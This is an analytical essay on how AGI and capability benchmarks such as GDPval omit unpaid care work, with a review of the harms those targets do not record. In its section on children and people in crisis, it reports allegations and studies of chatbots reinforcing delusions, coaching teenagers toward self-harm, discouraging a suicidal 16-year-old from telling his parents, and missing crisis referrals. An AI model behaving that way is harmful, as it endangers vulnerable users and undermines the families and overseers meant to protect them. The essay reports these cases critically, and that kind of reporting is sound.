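The rules make an exception when the patient is severely distressed and going along with a false belief would do no harm. A widow who asks when her husband will be home may not need to hear again that he is dead. The AI carer has to recognise whether correcting a patient would help or only hurt them.

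Tests of physical tasks usually reward finishing, so they can miss restraint. A robot that buttoned a woman's cardigan for her would reach the goal sooner than one that waited for her to do it. The score would not show that she had lost practice at something she could still do. Testers could specify in the goal who does the buttoning, but they would first have to decide how much struggling is good for her.

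### Unpaid, physical or hard to grade

Developers and testers might leave care out because nobody pays for it, because it is physical, or because its quality is hard to grade. These explanations often apply to the same work, so an auditor needs examples where some apply and others don't.

| Work | Paid? | Physical? | Hard to grade? | How it is tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An aide washes a client | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in GDPval |
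| A parent scrubs the bathroom floor | No | Yes | No | BEHAVIOR-1K |
| A friend comforts somebody | No | No | Yes | HEART |
| A parent books a doctor's appointment | No | No | No | OpenAI demonstration without a score |

Lack of pay does not fully explain which abilities go untested, since GDPval leaves out the aide, whose work is paid, while a test exists for cleaning the bathroom floor, even when that work is unpaid. The combination of physical work and difficult grading seems to matter most. Researchers have found ways to test physical work with a clear result and conversations whose quality is a matter of judgement, but hands-on care of a person is both physical and hard to grade.

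Lack of pay better explains why the doctor's appointment is left out, since a tester could easily check whether the booking was correct. It may also help explain why companies ignore tests that already exist. BEHAVIOR-1K was available when OpenAI launched Astra, but the launch table had no row for household work, though OpenAI may simply have considered robotics irrelevant to the product. We can't tell from four hand-picked examples how much each reason matters.

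Separating the reasons an ability goes untested is useful because they have different remedies. A company could add unpaid errands to its tests almost immediately. Testing physical care requires robots or much better simulated people, and testing work that is hard to grade requires experienced judges and rules they can agree on.

Stanford HAI explains that physical tests are hard to standardise because homes are unpredictable, robots differ, and people can do the same job well in many ways. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use an economic model to argue more broadly that automation now depends on whether people can measure the result, rather than on whether the work is routine. They note that the first widely used AI products made things people could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code.

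Some kinds of care may be easier to grade than people assume. In HEART, human raters agreed on about 80% of comparisons, while the professionals who judged GDPval's office work agreed on 71%. The tasks and scoring differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that people can't agree on what a supportive reply looks like. They may find it much harder to agree on whether ten years of care went well.

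Catalini and colleagues also warn about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Emotional support may be an example. A model can produce a sympathetic reply for almost nothing, and raters may like it, but nobody can cheaply find out whether the person is better off a year later. If so, companies may automate work that is hard to grade, rather than leave it to people, without knowing how well the machines do it.

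### Does ability on paid tasks carry over?

A defender of economic-value targets can reply that separate tests of care are unnecessary. On this view, a system that learns law, accounting and programming acquires general abilities, such as planning, remembering and understanding people, that it can also use in a nursery. The target then only has to sample enough work to detect general ability.

Household robotics now provides good evidence for this. Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on 14 tasks that their specialised robot model did badly. Astra's average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the specialist. Nobody changed Astra's weights, the numbers that training sets. It learned by practising in a simulator, studying human demonstrations and writing notes for later copies of itself.

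The comparison favours Astra because the team practised 27 tasks and picked the 14 partly by how well Astra had done in trials. But He and colleagues describe another system using Astra that tried all 100 tasks of the 2026 challenge once each and succeeded at 37%. That is about three times the 2025 winner's rate and not far below the 48.2% of the specialised system that won in 2026. On another robot benchmark, RoboDojo, Astra ranked above all 40 publicly available robot models it was compared with, according to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*.

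The abilities that carried over least are ones a carer needs. Astra had trouble with pouring, fast movements and precise placement, and sometimes knocked things over. It could get stuck when a task looked finished but wasn't. Larchenko and colleagues think more practice would fix many of these problems. Each episode also cost tens of dollars, which is a lot for one household chore.

AI's abilities have often been surprisingly uneven. A Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet Stanford HAI reports that the best model on a test of reading ordinary clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Newer models may have closed that gap, but it still shows that success at very hard problems did not guarantee success at an easy task that the Olympiad didn't test.

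EmoHarbor reports that models trained to reason did consistently better at emotional support than models without that training, which suggests that general ability helps. But models specialised in emotional support still struggled, and their gains did not carry over well to supporting a particular individual. If skill doesn't transfer reliably between two kinds of emotional support, it may not transfer from spreadsheet work to dementia care either.

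High scores on paid tasks are therefore a reason to expect some ability at unpaid ones, and a stronger reason than they were a year ago. But they can't replace a direct test where a mistake could injure someone. If general ability carries over well, a system that passes an office test should also do well on a sample of care tasks, so its developer loses nothing by including them.

### Care that depends on who gives it

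So far, the list has treated everything a carer does as something a good enough machine might do. The economist Susan Himmelweit questioned a similar assumption about people in *The Discovery of "Unpaid Work"* (*Feminist Economics*, 1995). When economists began to count housework, they took their idea of work from paid jobs, where it usually doesn't matter who does a task as long as it's done properly. A lot of housework fits this idea, but Himmelweit argued that much caring does not, because the carer's relationship with the person they care for is part of what they give.

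If she is right, economic-value targets leave out some things that are not abilities. Suppose the mother with dementia looks forward all day to her daughter's visit. If a kind and highly trained stranger came instead, made better conversation and noticed the sore gums sooner, the mother would still be disappointed, because the stranger isn't her daughter. A robot would disappoint her for the same reason, however well it was trained.

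An auditor can check an activity by asking whether the expert stranger could do it as well as the relative. If so, a machine that can't do it as well lacks an ability that a target could test. If the stranger would also fail, the auditor should record the activity as dependent on a relationship and leave it off the list of abilities.

| Part of the care | Could an expert stranger do it? |
|---|---|
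| Washing the mother safely | Yes, perhaps better than the daughter |
| Telling the doctor how she has changed | Yes, with good records |
| Helping the family to agree | Often, and being an outsider may help |
| Deciding what she would have wanted | Partly, but the stranger never knew her when she was well |
| Being the person she waits for | No |

Under this check, critics also cannot count every hour of family care as evidence of an untested ability, since some of those hours matter mainly because of who is there.

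Himmelweit's objection can go too far. Much care is routine, and families already delegate it to nurseries, cleaners and paid care aides. Many people would also like to hand over more of their housework. In *Why Automate This?*, Ray, Li and colleagues (2025) compared what 1,949 people in the BEHAVIOR-1K survey wanted robots to do with national data on how long activities take and how people feel while doing them. Among household activities, cleaning ranked near the top of what people wanted robots to do, and preparing food ranked last.

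The time an activity took was almost unrelated to whether people wanted a robot to do it, with a correlation of 0.03 between the two rankings. People were more willing to give up activities that made them less happy (a correlation of −0.36) or caused them more pain (0.30). These moderate correlations don't prove that unhappiness causes the wish for a robot, but they fit the idea that people want to keep the parts of home life they value. Ray and colleagues note that people seem to enjoy cooking and dislike cleaning up afterwards. A family might therefore cook dinner themselves and leave the dishes to a machine.

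The survey is weaker evidence about care, because respondents said what they wanted a robot to do for them. People who receive care weren't asked whom they wanted to receive it from. The answers also depend on who does the work now. Men ranked laundry much higher than women did as a job for robots, although men spend much less time on it. Women gave higher priority to repairs and gardening. A benchmark that selects tasks by popular demand will partly reflect these differences.

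The auditor can split the evening with the toddler in the same way. Wiping up the milk, washing the dishes and folding the laundry are routine, and robots are already learning similar tasks. Few tests measure an expert babysitter's ability to carry the child away from the oven or notice the sore ear. The bedtime story is harder to place. A machine might read it beautifully, and a tired father would sometimes be glad of the help, but its reading ability doesn't matter on nights when the girl wants her father.

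## Listing the harms a target does not record

A system could pass every test on a list of abilities, including tests of care, and still leave its users worse off. Most capability targets have no way to record this harm. GDP has the same gap, which economists have studied for much longer.

When calculating GDP, national accountants do not subtract the damage that production causes, and they add what people pay to prevent or repair it. Economists call these payments defensive expenditure. Leipert (1989), in *Social Costs of the Economic Process and National Accounts*, examined evidence that they were taking up a growing share of national product.

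A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a hypothetical economy that produces an extra $200 billion of goods and services, along with pollution that makes people worse off by $300 billion. On balance people have lost $100 billion, but GDP rises by $200 billion. If they also spend $40 billion of their savings on air filters, GDP rises by $240 billion, although the filters undo only part of the damage.

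In a 1968 speech that a senator read out at a U.S. Senate hearing forty years later, Robert Kennedy complained that gross national product "counts air pollution", cigarette advertising and ambulances. He was only partly right, because accountants count cars and ambulances but not exhaust fumes, as a column in The Jordan Times explains.

Economists have tried to correct this. The Stiglitz Commission (2009) gave defensive expenditure a section in its draft report, and Muller's *Toward the Measurement of Net Economic Welfare* (2014) set the damage from air pollution against the US accounts for three separate years. It is hard to decide which spending is defensive, though. Heating protects people from the cold, but few would say that economic growth made it necessary.

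An AI auditor can use a simpler rule, which counts spending as defensive if nobody would need it without the AI system. For example, a school might buy software to detect essays written by chatbots. If one company sold the chatbot to the students and the detector to the school, profit from both sales would count toward a profit target of $100 billion.

### Catastrophic mistakes in GDPval

In GDPval's headline score, a report with clumsy formatting and a report with a dangerous medical error can each count as one loss.

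Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much money a model could save. In their "try once, then fix" scenario, an expert asks the model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of the review, w is how often the model beats an expert, and H is the cost of an expert working alone. In 2025, GPT-5 cost less than a dollar a task and won 39% of the time. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86, while an expert working alone cost $361. The total is about

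$1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

so using the model saves about $54 a task.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer notices when the model's work is worse than an expert's. Other experts rated the model's work that had lost to a professional's and marked about 3% of it as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Their instructions gave examples such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 failed at 61% of tasks, its work on up to 1.8% of all tasks would contain a catastrophic mistake. The loss per mistake that would cancel the $54 saving depends on how many of these mistakes the reviewer misses.

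| Share of catastrophic mistakes missed | Tasks affected | Average loss that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 55 | $3,000 |
| Half | 1 in 110 | $5,900 |
| One in ten | 1 in 550 | $30,000 |
| One in a hundred | 1 in 5,500 | $300,000 |

$3,000 is a small loss for a wrong diagnosis, but reviewers would probably catch many of the worst mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately high in some fields. They estimate neither the average loss nor the share of mistakes that reviewers would miss.

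In other ways the formula understates the model's value. The most common rating for GPT-5's failures was "acceptable but subpar", and a busy firm might use such work as it is. If experts redid only the 29% of failures rated bad or catastrophic, the saving would rise to about $210 a task. The formula also ignores the terrible mistakes that human professionals make. An auditor should count against the model only the mistakes it makes beyond the human rate.

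GPT-5 is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. A newer model may make fewer catastrophic mistakes, but people may also check its work less carefully. An auditor would need new ratings and a test of how many mistakes reviewers miss. It also matters who bears the loss, because the employer keeps the $54 while much of the harm from a wrong diagnosis falls on the patient.

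### Emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to use text or one of two styles of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the end of the four weeks, people who had talked to the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for each person's starting levels.

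This doesn't prove that long conversations caused the harm, because people chose how long to talk. Someone who became lonelier during the month may have talked more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of cause in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, because they randomised the chatbot's behaviour. They altered the internal activity of an AI model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and personal. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

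The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also increased the number of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and the warm versions had no detectable effect, good or bad, on people's emotional or social health.

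In their first conversation, people in the trial rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who asks raters to compare single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month.

It is still uncertain whether chatbots make people lonelier. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day using the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games, and found no overall difference in social health between the groups after three weeks.

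Longer studies have more worrying results but weaker evidence about cause. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with different personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavy social use had lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with others in person. But the study measured time with other people only in the second survey, so it can't show whether chatbots replaced friends or people with fewer friends talked more to chatbots.

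Social use of chatbots may make people lonelier, and loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports on more than 2,000 adults over 12 months. Greater social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single-question measure, but did not predict less social connection on a broader measure. People who felt less connected on the broader measure later turned to chatbots more.

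Users themselves bear this harm, and those with the fewest friends may bear most of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions.

### Children and people in crisis

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It also said that no system can be perfect.

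No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states answer that the new version may be no less dangerous.

Evidence from outside the courts is serious but doesn't establish how often chatbots cause harm. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describe two teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. In one case, the chatbot discouraged a 16-year-old from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. But Zuromski and colleagues found no research that followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide. Chatbots could raise that risk for some young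 people and lower it for others.

Surveys suggest that the problem goes beyond a few cases. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. These are the teenagers' own accounts, and such a survey can't show what they did afterwards or whether they were already in danger.

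Researchers can test a chatbot's replies more directly. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the new version. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. New accounts sent parents no alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but accounts with weeks of such conversations did.

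OpenAI disputes these results. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). That could explain why only older accounts sent alerts, but it doesn't obviously explain the missed referrals. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses.

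Children and their families bear these harms first. A company may eventually pay for some of the harm, as when Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over child safety on its platforms. A profit target would record such a payment, though perhaps years after the harm, while a test of office tasks would never record it.

### Loss of skill

GDPval grades the finished file, so the score doesn't depend on whether the person who asked for it learned anything or forgot how to make one. Several randomised experiments have tested what people can do once they no longer have the AI.

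In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. After 15 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more. People who had used AI did worse on these and were less persistent. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so this is good evidence that the AI caused the difference, at least for a few minutes.

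Professionals can have the same problem when they learn something new. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster. Engineers who handed the work to the AI tended to learn less than those who stayed involved, but the engineers chose how to use it, so better learners may have been more likely to stay involved.

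Whether an assistant harms learning can depend heavily on how it is designed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a trial in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help improved students' practice scores but lowered their later scores when they worked without it. A version that guided students step by step largely removed the harm. A test that checks only whether the model answers correctly would rate the two versions about the same.

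Much less is known about whether experienced workers lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics where doctors began using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when 19 experienced doctors worked without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

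A fall of that size could matter a great deal to patients, who would bear the harm without having chosen to use AI. But the study only compared three months before with three months after, and the patients may have differed or something else may have changed at the clinics. The result is a reason to run better studies, but it doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse.

### Work passed to households

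When a company automates a service, its customers may have to check the results and correct the mistakes. This resembles Coyle's example of people who book their own flights, except that the work appears only when something goes wrong.

Suppose an energy company replaces its telephone staff with an AI system and saves $5 on each enquiry. Out of 1,000 enquiries, the system gets 100 wrong, and each mistake takes a customer 45 minutes to sort out. The company saves $5,000 and its customers lose 75 hours, worth $1,275 at $17 an hour, so automation is still worthwhile overall. If the system got 400 enquiries wrong, customers would lose 300 hours, worth $5,100, more than the company saved. The company would record the same $5,000 saving in both cases unless customers complained or left.

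These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence about real households. One documented example is ChatGPT for Teens. As the Youth AI Safety Institute explains, parents who want its controls have to link their account to their child's, choose quiet hours and study hours, manage settings and respond to alerts. OpenAI's product clearly creates this work, but the institute didn't measure how long it takes. Mothers probably do more of it, since women already do more of the paperwork and planning at home.

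Checking a model's work could take a lot of time. In GDPval, experts needed nearly two hours per task, and their employers would pay for that time. A family that uses AI to appeal an insurance decision has to check the work itself, usually without an expert's knowledge.

### Benefits that go unrecorded

An auditor who lists only harms will give a false picture, because the same targets also leave out benefits. If AI saves a father an hour on school forms and he spends it at the park with his daughter, neither GDP nor GDPval changes. OpenAI's demonstrations of AI doing errands suggest that such savings are possible, but they don't show how large the savings are over a year.

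Chatbots can also comfort people who have nobody to talk to. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily conversation with a chatbot. The control group also became less lonely, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring, but on most days people who had just chatted were less lonely than the control group. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* cites early evidence that mental health programmes using generative AI help people more than staying on a waiting list does.

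How much a chatbot helps someone depends on what they would otherwise do. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a two-week experiment with 296 new university students. Students who texted a supportive chatbot did not get the same benefit as those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student. For a student who could easily meet others, the chatbot is a poor substitute. A housebound widow may not have that option, though the experiment didn't include people like her.

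AI can improve skills as well as weaken them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another trial, in which 211 people took a supervised test without help. Those who had access to an AI assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later, especially among people who had asked the assistant for explanations.

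| Area of life | Possible loss | Possible gain | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Growing attachment without better health | Short-term relief from loneliness | Users, and friends who see less of them |
| Mental health | Missed crises or harmful advice | Some help while waiting for treatment | People in distress and their families |
| Learning | Weaker performance without AI | Better understanding after explanations | Learners, and people who later rely on them |
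| Time at home | Checking, correcting and supervising | Faster errands and paperwork | Whoever runs the household |

The auditor shouldn't add the two middle columns together. Saving a million parents an hour each does not compensate the family of a teenager who dies, and the gains and losses often fall on different people.

### Capability tests and safety tests

A developer could object that none of these harms belongs in a capability target. Capability tests measure what a system can do, safety evaluations measure how it might cause harm, and mixing the two makes both harder to interpret. GDPx already has this problem, because refusing dangerous requests can lower a model's score. If testers instead subtracted points for danger, a very powerful and dangerous system might get a mediocre score when governments most needed to know how powerful it was.

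This is a good argument for reporting the two results separately, but it doesn't cover every harm. An AI that makes a dangerous error in a care plan has done the nursing task badly, and the severity of the error counts toward how well it can do the job, as it would for a nurse. Catastrophic mistakes on a tested task therefore belong in the capability result, while the effects of long-term use can go in a safety report.

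The objection also depends on someone testing for those effects. None of the six safety rows in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra measures emotional dependence, replies to a suicidal teenager or loss of skill. The row for false statements is somewhat relevant to household work, since a more accurate model needs less checking.

A launch table is only part of what a company publishes, and OpenAI's safety work does cover emotional dependence and mental health crises. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Its published rules for users under 18 also say that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence.

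The quality of the available tests is also a problem. Zuromski and colleagues report that the latest models get nearly perfect scores on existing benchmarks for suicide risk, so the benchmarks no longer show which models are safer. None was designed specifically for young people, who often hint at their distress over many messages. Most studies instead use a single message written by a researcher. Companies can also choose the measures they use to judge their own products.

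Even a good test of a chatbot's replies can't detect every harm, because dependence and loss of skill are changes in people. A tester can read a reply to see whether it encourages someone to rely on the chatbot, but has to follow users for weeks to find out whether they do. OpenAI has already helped run a four-week trial of this kind with MIT. To measure loss of skill, a company could take the AI away at the end of such a trial and test what people can still do.

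## Writing a target that covers more or says what it omits

An auditor who finds gaps in a target can respond in several ways. The mildest is to keep the economic target but give it a more modest name, and the most drastic is to stop treating AGI as a goal.

### Keep the economic target and name it narrowly

OpenAI could describe a GDPval score as "the share of file-based office tasks, from 44 US occupations, on which the model matches a professional". The phrase is clumsy, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for a claim about general intelligence. The scoring and results would stay the same, so old and new models would remain comparable.

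Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "AGI" for human-level thinking and use "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people, making human labour economically obsolete. A finance ministry could therefore ask forecasters about Replacement AI without mentioning AGI.

The target should also come with a list of exclusions, preferably with the size of each. A target based on paid work could state that it omits half of Americans' working time. The GDPval paper lists its exclusions openly, but people who see only a leaderboard never read them. A limit stated in the target's name is more likely to reach them, because journalists have to use some name when they report the score.

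A narrow name makes clear what a score measures, but it gives nobody a reason to test the work that the name excludes. A company that has promised to build AGI also has little to gain from announcing a less exciting goal.

### Add a satellite benchmark

National accountants put unpaid work in a satellite account, and AI testers could do the same. They would draw tasks from time-use surveys instead of wage data, keep those that pass the third-person criterion, and report the results beside the main score.

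Errands are the easiest place to start. Testers could invent 200 families, each with an insurer, a calendar and a few complications, such as a child's nut allergy. A model would get credit for booking a doctor only if the clinic took the family's insurance and the model sent no private details to the wrong place. Housework, supportive conversation and hands-on care would each need their own score, because a high average could hide a total failure in one of them.

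No leading lab publishes such a benchmark, but parts of a first version exist, such as the BEHAVIOR Challenge for simulated housework. The table would have to list hands-on care as "not tested", so that readers see a gap they could miss if the row were left out.

The main danger is that people will ignore the satellite score, as they mostly ignore household accounts. A lab could reduce this danger by publishing both scores in the same table, for the same version of the model. But it could still announce AGI with half the satellite results missing, because the satellite score doesn't change the main definition.

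### Replace economic value with cognitive abilities

Morris and colleagues grade performance from "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", and define the grades in between by percentiles of skilled adults. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, but noted that firm ratings would need a standard benchmark.

*Levels of AGI* calls for testers to choose tasks that people value socially or artistically as well as economically, so planning a funeral or comforting a friend could count. But physical tasks are optional, and the definition keeps the word that causes the most trouble in the Charter, "most". A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks", and the definition doesn't settle how to count tasks. The scale also classes systems only as narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh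 and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality.

Google DeepMind has since published a plan for the missing tests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide thinking into ten faculties:

- perception, attention, memory, learning and reasoning
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text or movement
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
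- executive functions, such as planning and holding back a habitual response
- problem solving and social cognition

Testers would give people and AI systems the same private tasks, then report the percentage of people each system outperforms on each faculty. There are no results yet, and the published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

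The taxonomy by Burnell and colleagues includes much of what a carer needs. It lists social perception, which helps a carer notice a toddler's sore ear, and the ability to shift attention, which helps them deal with spilt milk while the sauce boils. But it doesn't cover touch in detail, even though Burnell and colleagues say touch could be highly useful for cooking. The social skills it lists are cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. They don't include comforting someone or staying responsible for one person over years.

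It also matters which people a system is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system could beat 90% of that sample at calming a frightened dementia patient and still do worse than most people who have done it for a year. The sample would also exclude experienced carers who left school early.

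Hendrycks and colleagues give a single score by adapting tests that psychologists use on people and weighting ten abilities at 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now obsolete, so the scores mainly illustrate the method. The definition deliberately excludes movement and touch. It spreads social skills across other abilities, so recognising emotion in a face counts towards vision.

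Hearing is one of the ten abilities. A deaf professor would lose much of its 10% of the score, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, reports a related criticism from disability advocates, who object that intelligence tests for people ignore how disabled people perform within a broader social context. The paper also calls the preference for mental over physical tasks a value judgement, like the preference for paid work.

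GPT-5 got its 57% despite scoring zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system with 90% could have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the arithmetic instead, on the grounds that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. It combines the scores with an exponent, p. A standard formula of this kind is

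AGIₚ = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

where sᵢ is the score on ability i, from 0 to 1. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls towards zero, weak abilities pull the result down further, and it approaches the geometric mean.

GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero because it scores zero on memory. If its memory score rose to just 10%, the average would rise to 58% and the geometric mean to about 49%. The geometric mean exposes a missing ability, but it also rises sharply when that ability becomes barely useful. A minimum score for each ability would be easier to understand. It would also suit care tasks, since a robot that reads stories well but can't hold a child safely is not a safe babysitter.

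### Measure how efficiently a system learns

The ARC Prize Foundation says an AGI would be able to learn "any skill a human can" at least as efficiently as people do. Its current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that about 500 members of the public tried the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, and a system that needs more actions counts as less efficient.

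Chollet (2026), who devised the tests, reported in March that the best AI systems scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has now scored 100% with the second setup.

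A target based on such a test has to specify the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did three times as well, with no change to the model itself, once it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories.

The foundation's definition is wider than the Charter's because it covers "any skill a human can" acquire, which includes bathing a baby. But ARC-AGI-3 avoids language and outside knowledge, and its games have fixed rules and clear goals, so it leaves out nearly all work, paid or unpaid. ARC Prize says the games lack the complexity of the real world.

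Testers could apply the idea to care by counting how many visits a system needs to learn a new client's routine and comparing that with how many a new aide needs. They would have to change the scoring, though, because a wrong move in a bathroom can break a client's hip, whereas one in a puzzle only uses up an action.

### Drop AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think better definitions won't be enough. Besides the goal lottery, they describe several traps that talk of AGI makes worse. People who use the same word wrongly assume they agree, and vague concepts make experiments hard to refute. Researchers present political choices as technical ones, use a tool's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for, and leave out the people and disciplines that could help them decide.

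Their alternative is to pursue many specific goals and let more people choose them. One goal might be to halve, within two years, the time family carers spend on insurance paperwork, without increasing the number of wrongly refused claims. Each goal has its own measure and there is no overall score, so there is no single latest result to report.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether researchers could keep AGI as a goal and improve its definition. They call Morris and colleagues' attempt thoughtful and admit that they can't rule out success. But they argue that people usually want AGI as a goal because it promises a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now carries too much hype for careful definitions to contain. They are also sceptical of ARC because they fear it encourages researchers to chase high scores.

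Specific goals don't necessarily cover more kinds of work, however. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is specific but has nothing to do with care. If AI companies dropped AGI as a goal and chose new goals by revenue, unpaid work might get less attention than it does now. The proposal to include more people in choosing goals therefore matters more here than the proposal to be specific. Regulators and forecasters may also still need a measure of overall ability, since by tracking only separate successes they could miss the arrival of a system that is dangerous because it can do so many things.

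Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the definitions of Morris and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

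The table applies the four audit questions to each option.

| Option | What is inside the boundary? | What weight does it get? | Who or what sets the quality standard? | Does anyone subtract losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow economic target | Listed paid work | Wages or equal weights, if stated | Professionals | Only if testers report serious errors |
| Satellite benchmark | Unpaid work that someone else could do | Hours, kept apart from the main score | Experienced people and those they help | Testers would have to add this |
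| Levels of AGI | Cognitive tasks | Unclear, because of "most" | Percentiles of skilled adults | No, risks are listed separately |
| Ten faculties | Mental abilities, with little on touch | None, since the result is a profile | A sample of educated adults | No, behaviour needs other tests |
| A Definition of AGI | Mental abilities | 10% for each of ten | A well-educated adult | Only for invented facts |
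| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzles | Nothing else counts | The median successful player | Only for wasted actions |
| Separate goals | Whatever people choose | No common scale | Set for each goal | Set for each goal |

### Should care be a target at all?

Some of the people who study, give or receive care have reasons to doubt that testing it more is an improvement, though it has looked like one so far.

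Suppose a man can't get out of bed alone. He wakes at six, and his aide arrives at eleven. A machine that could lift him safely at six would give him five more hours out of bed each day without replacing anyone, because nobody is there to help him at that hour. Companies might build it sooner if a public score showed how close their machines were to doing this.

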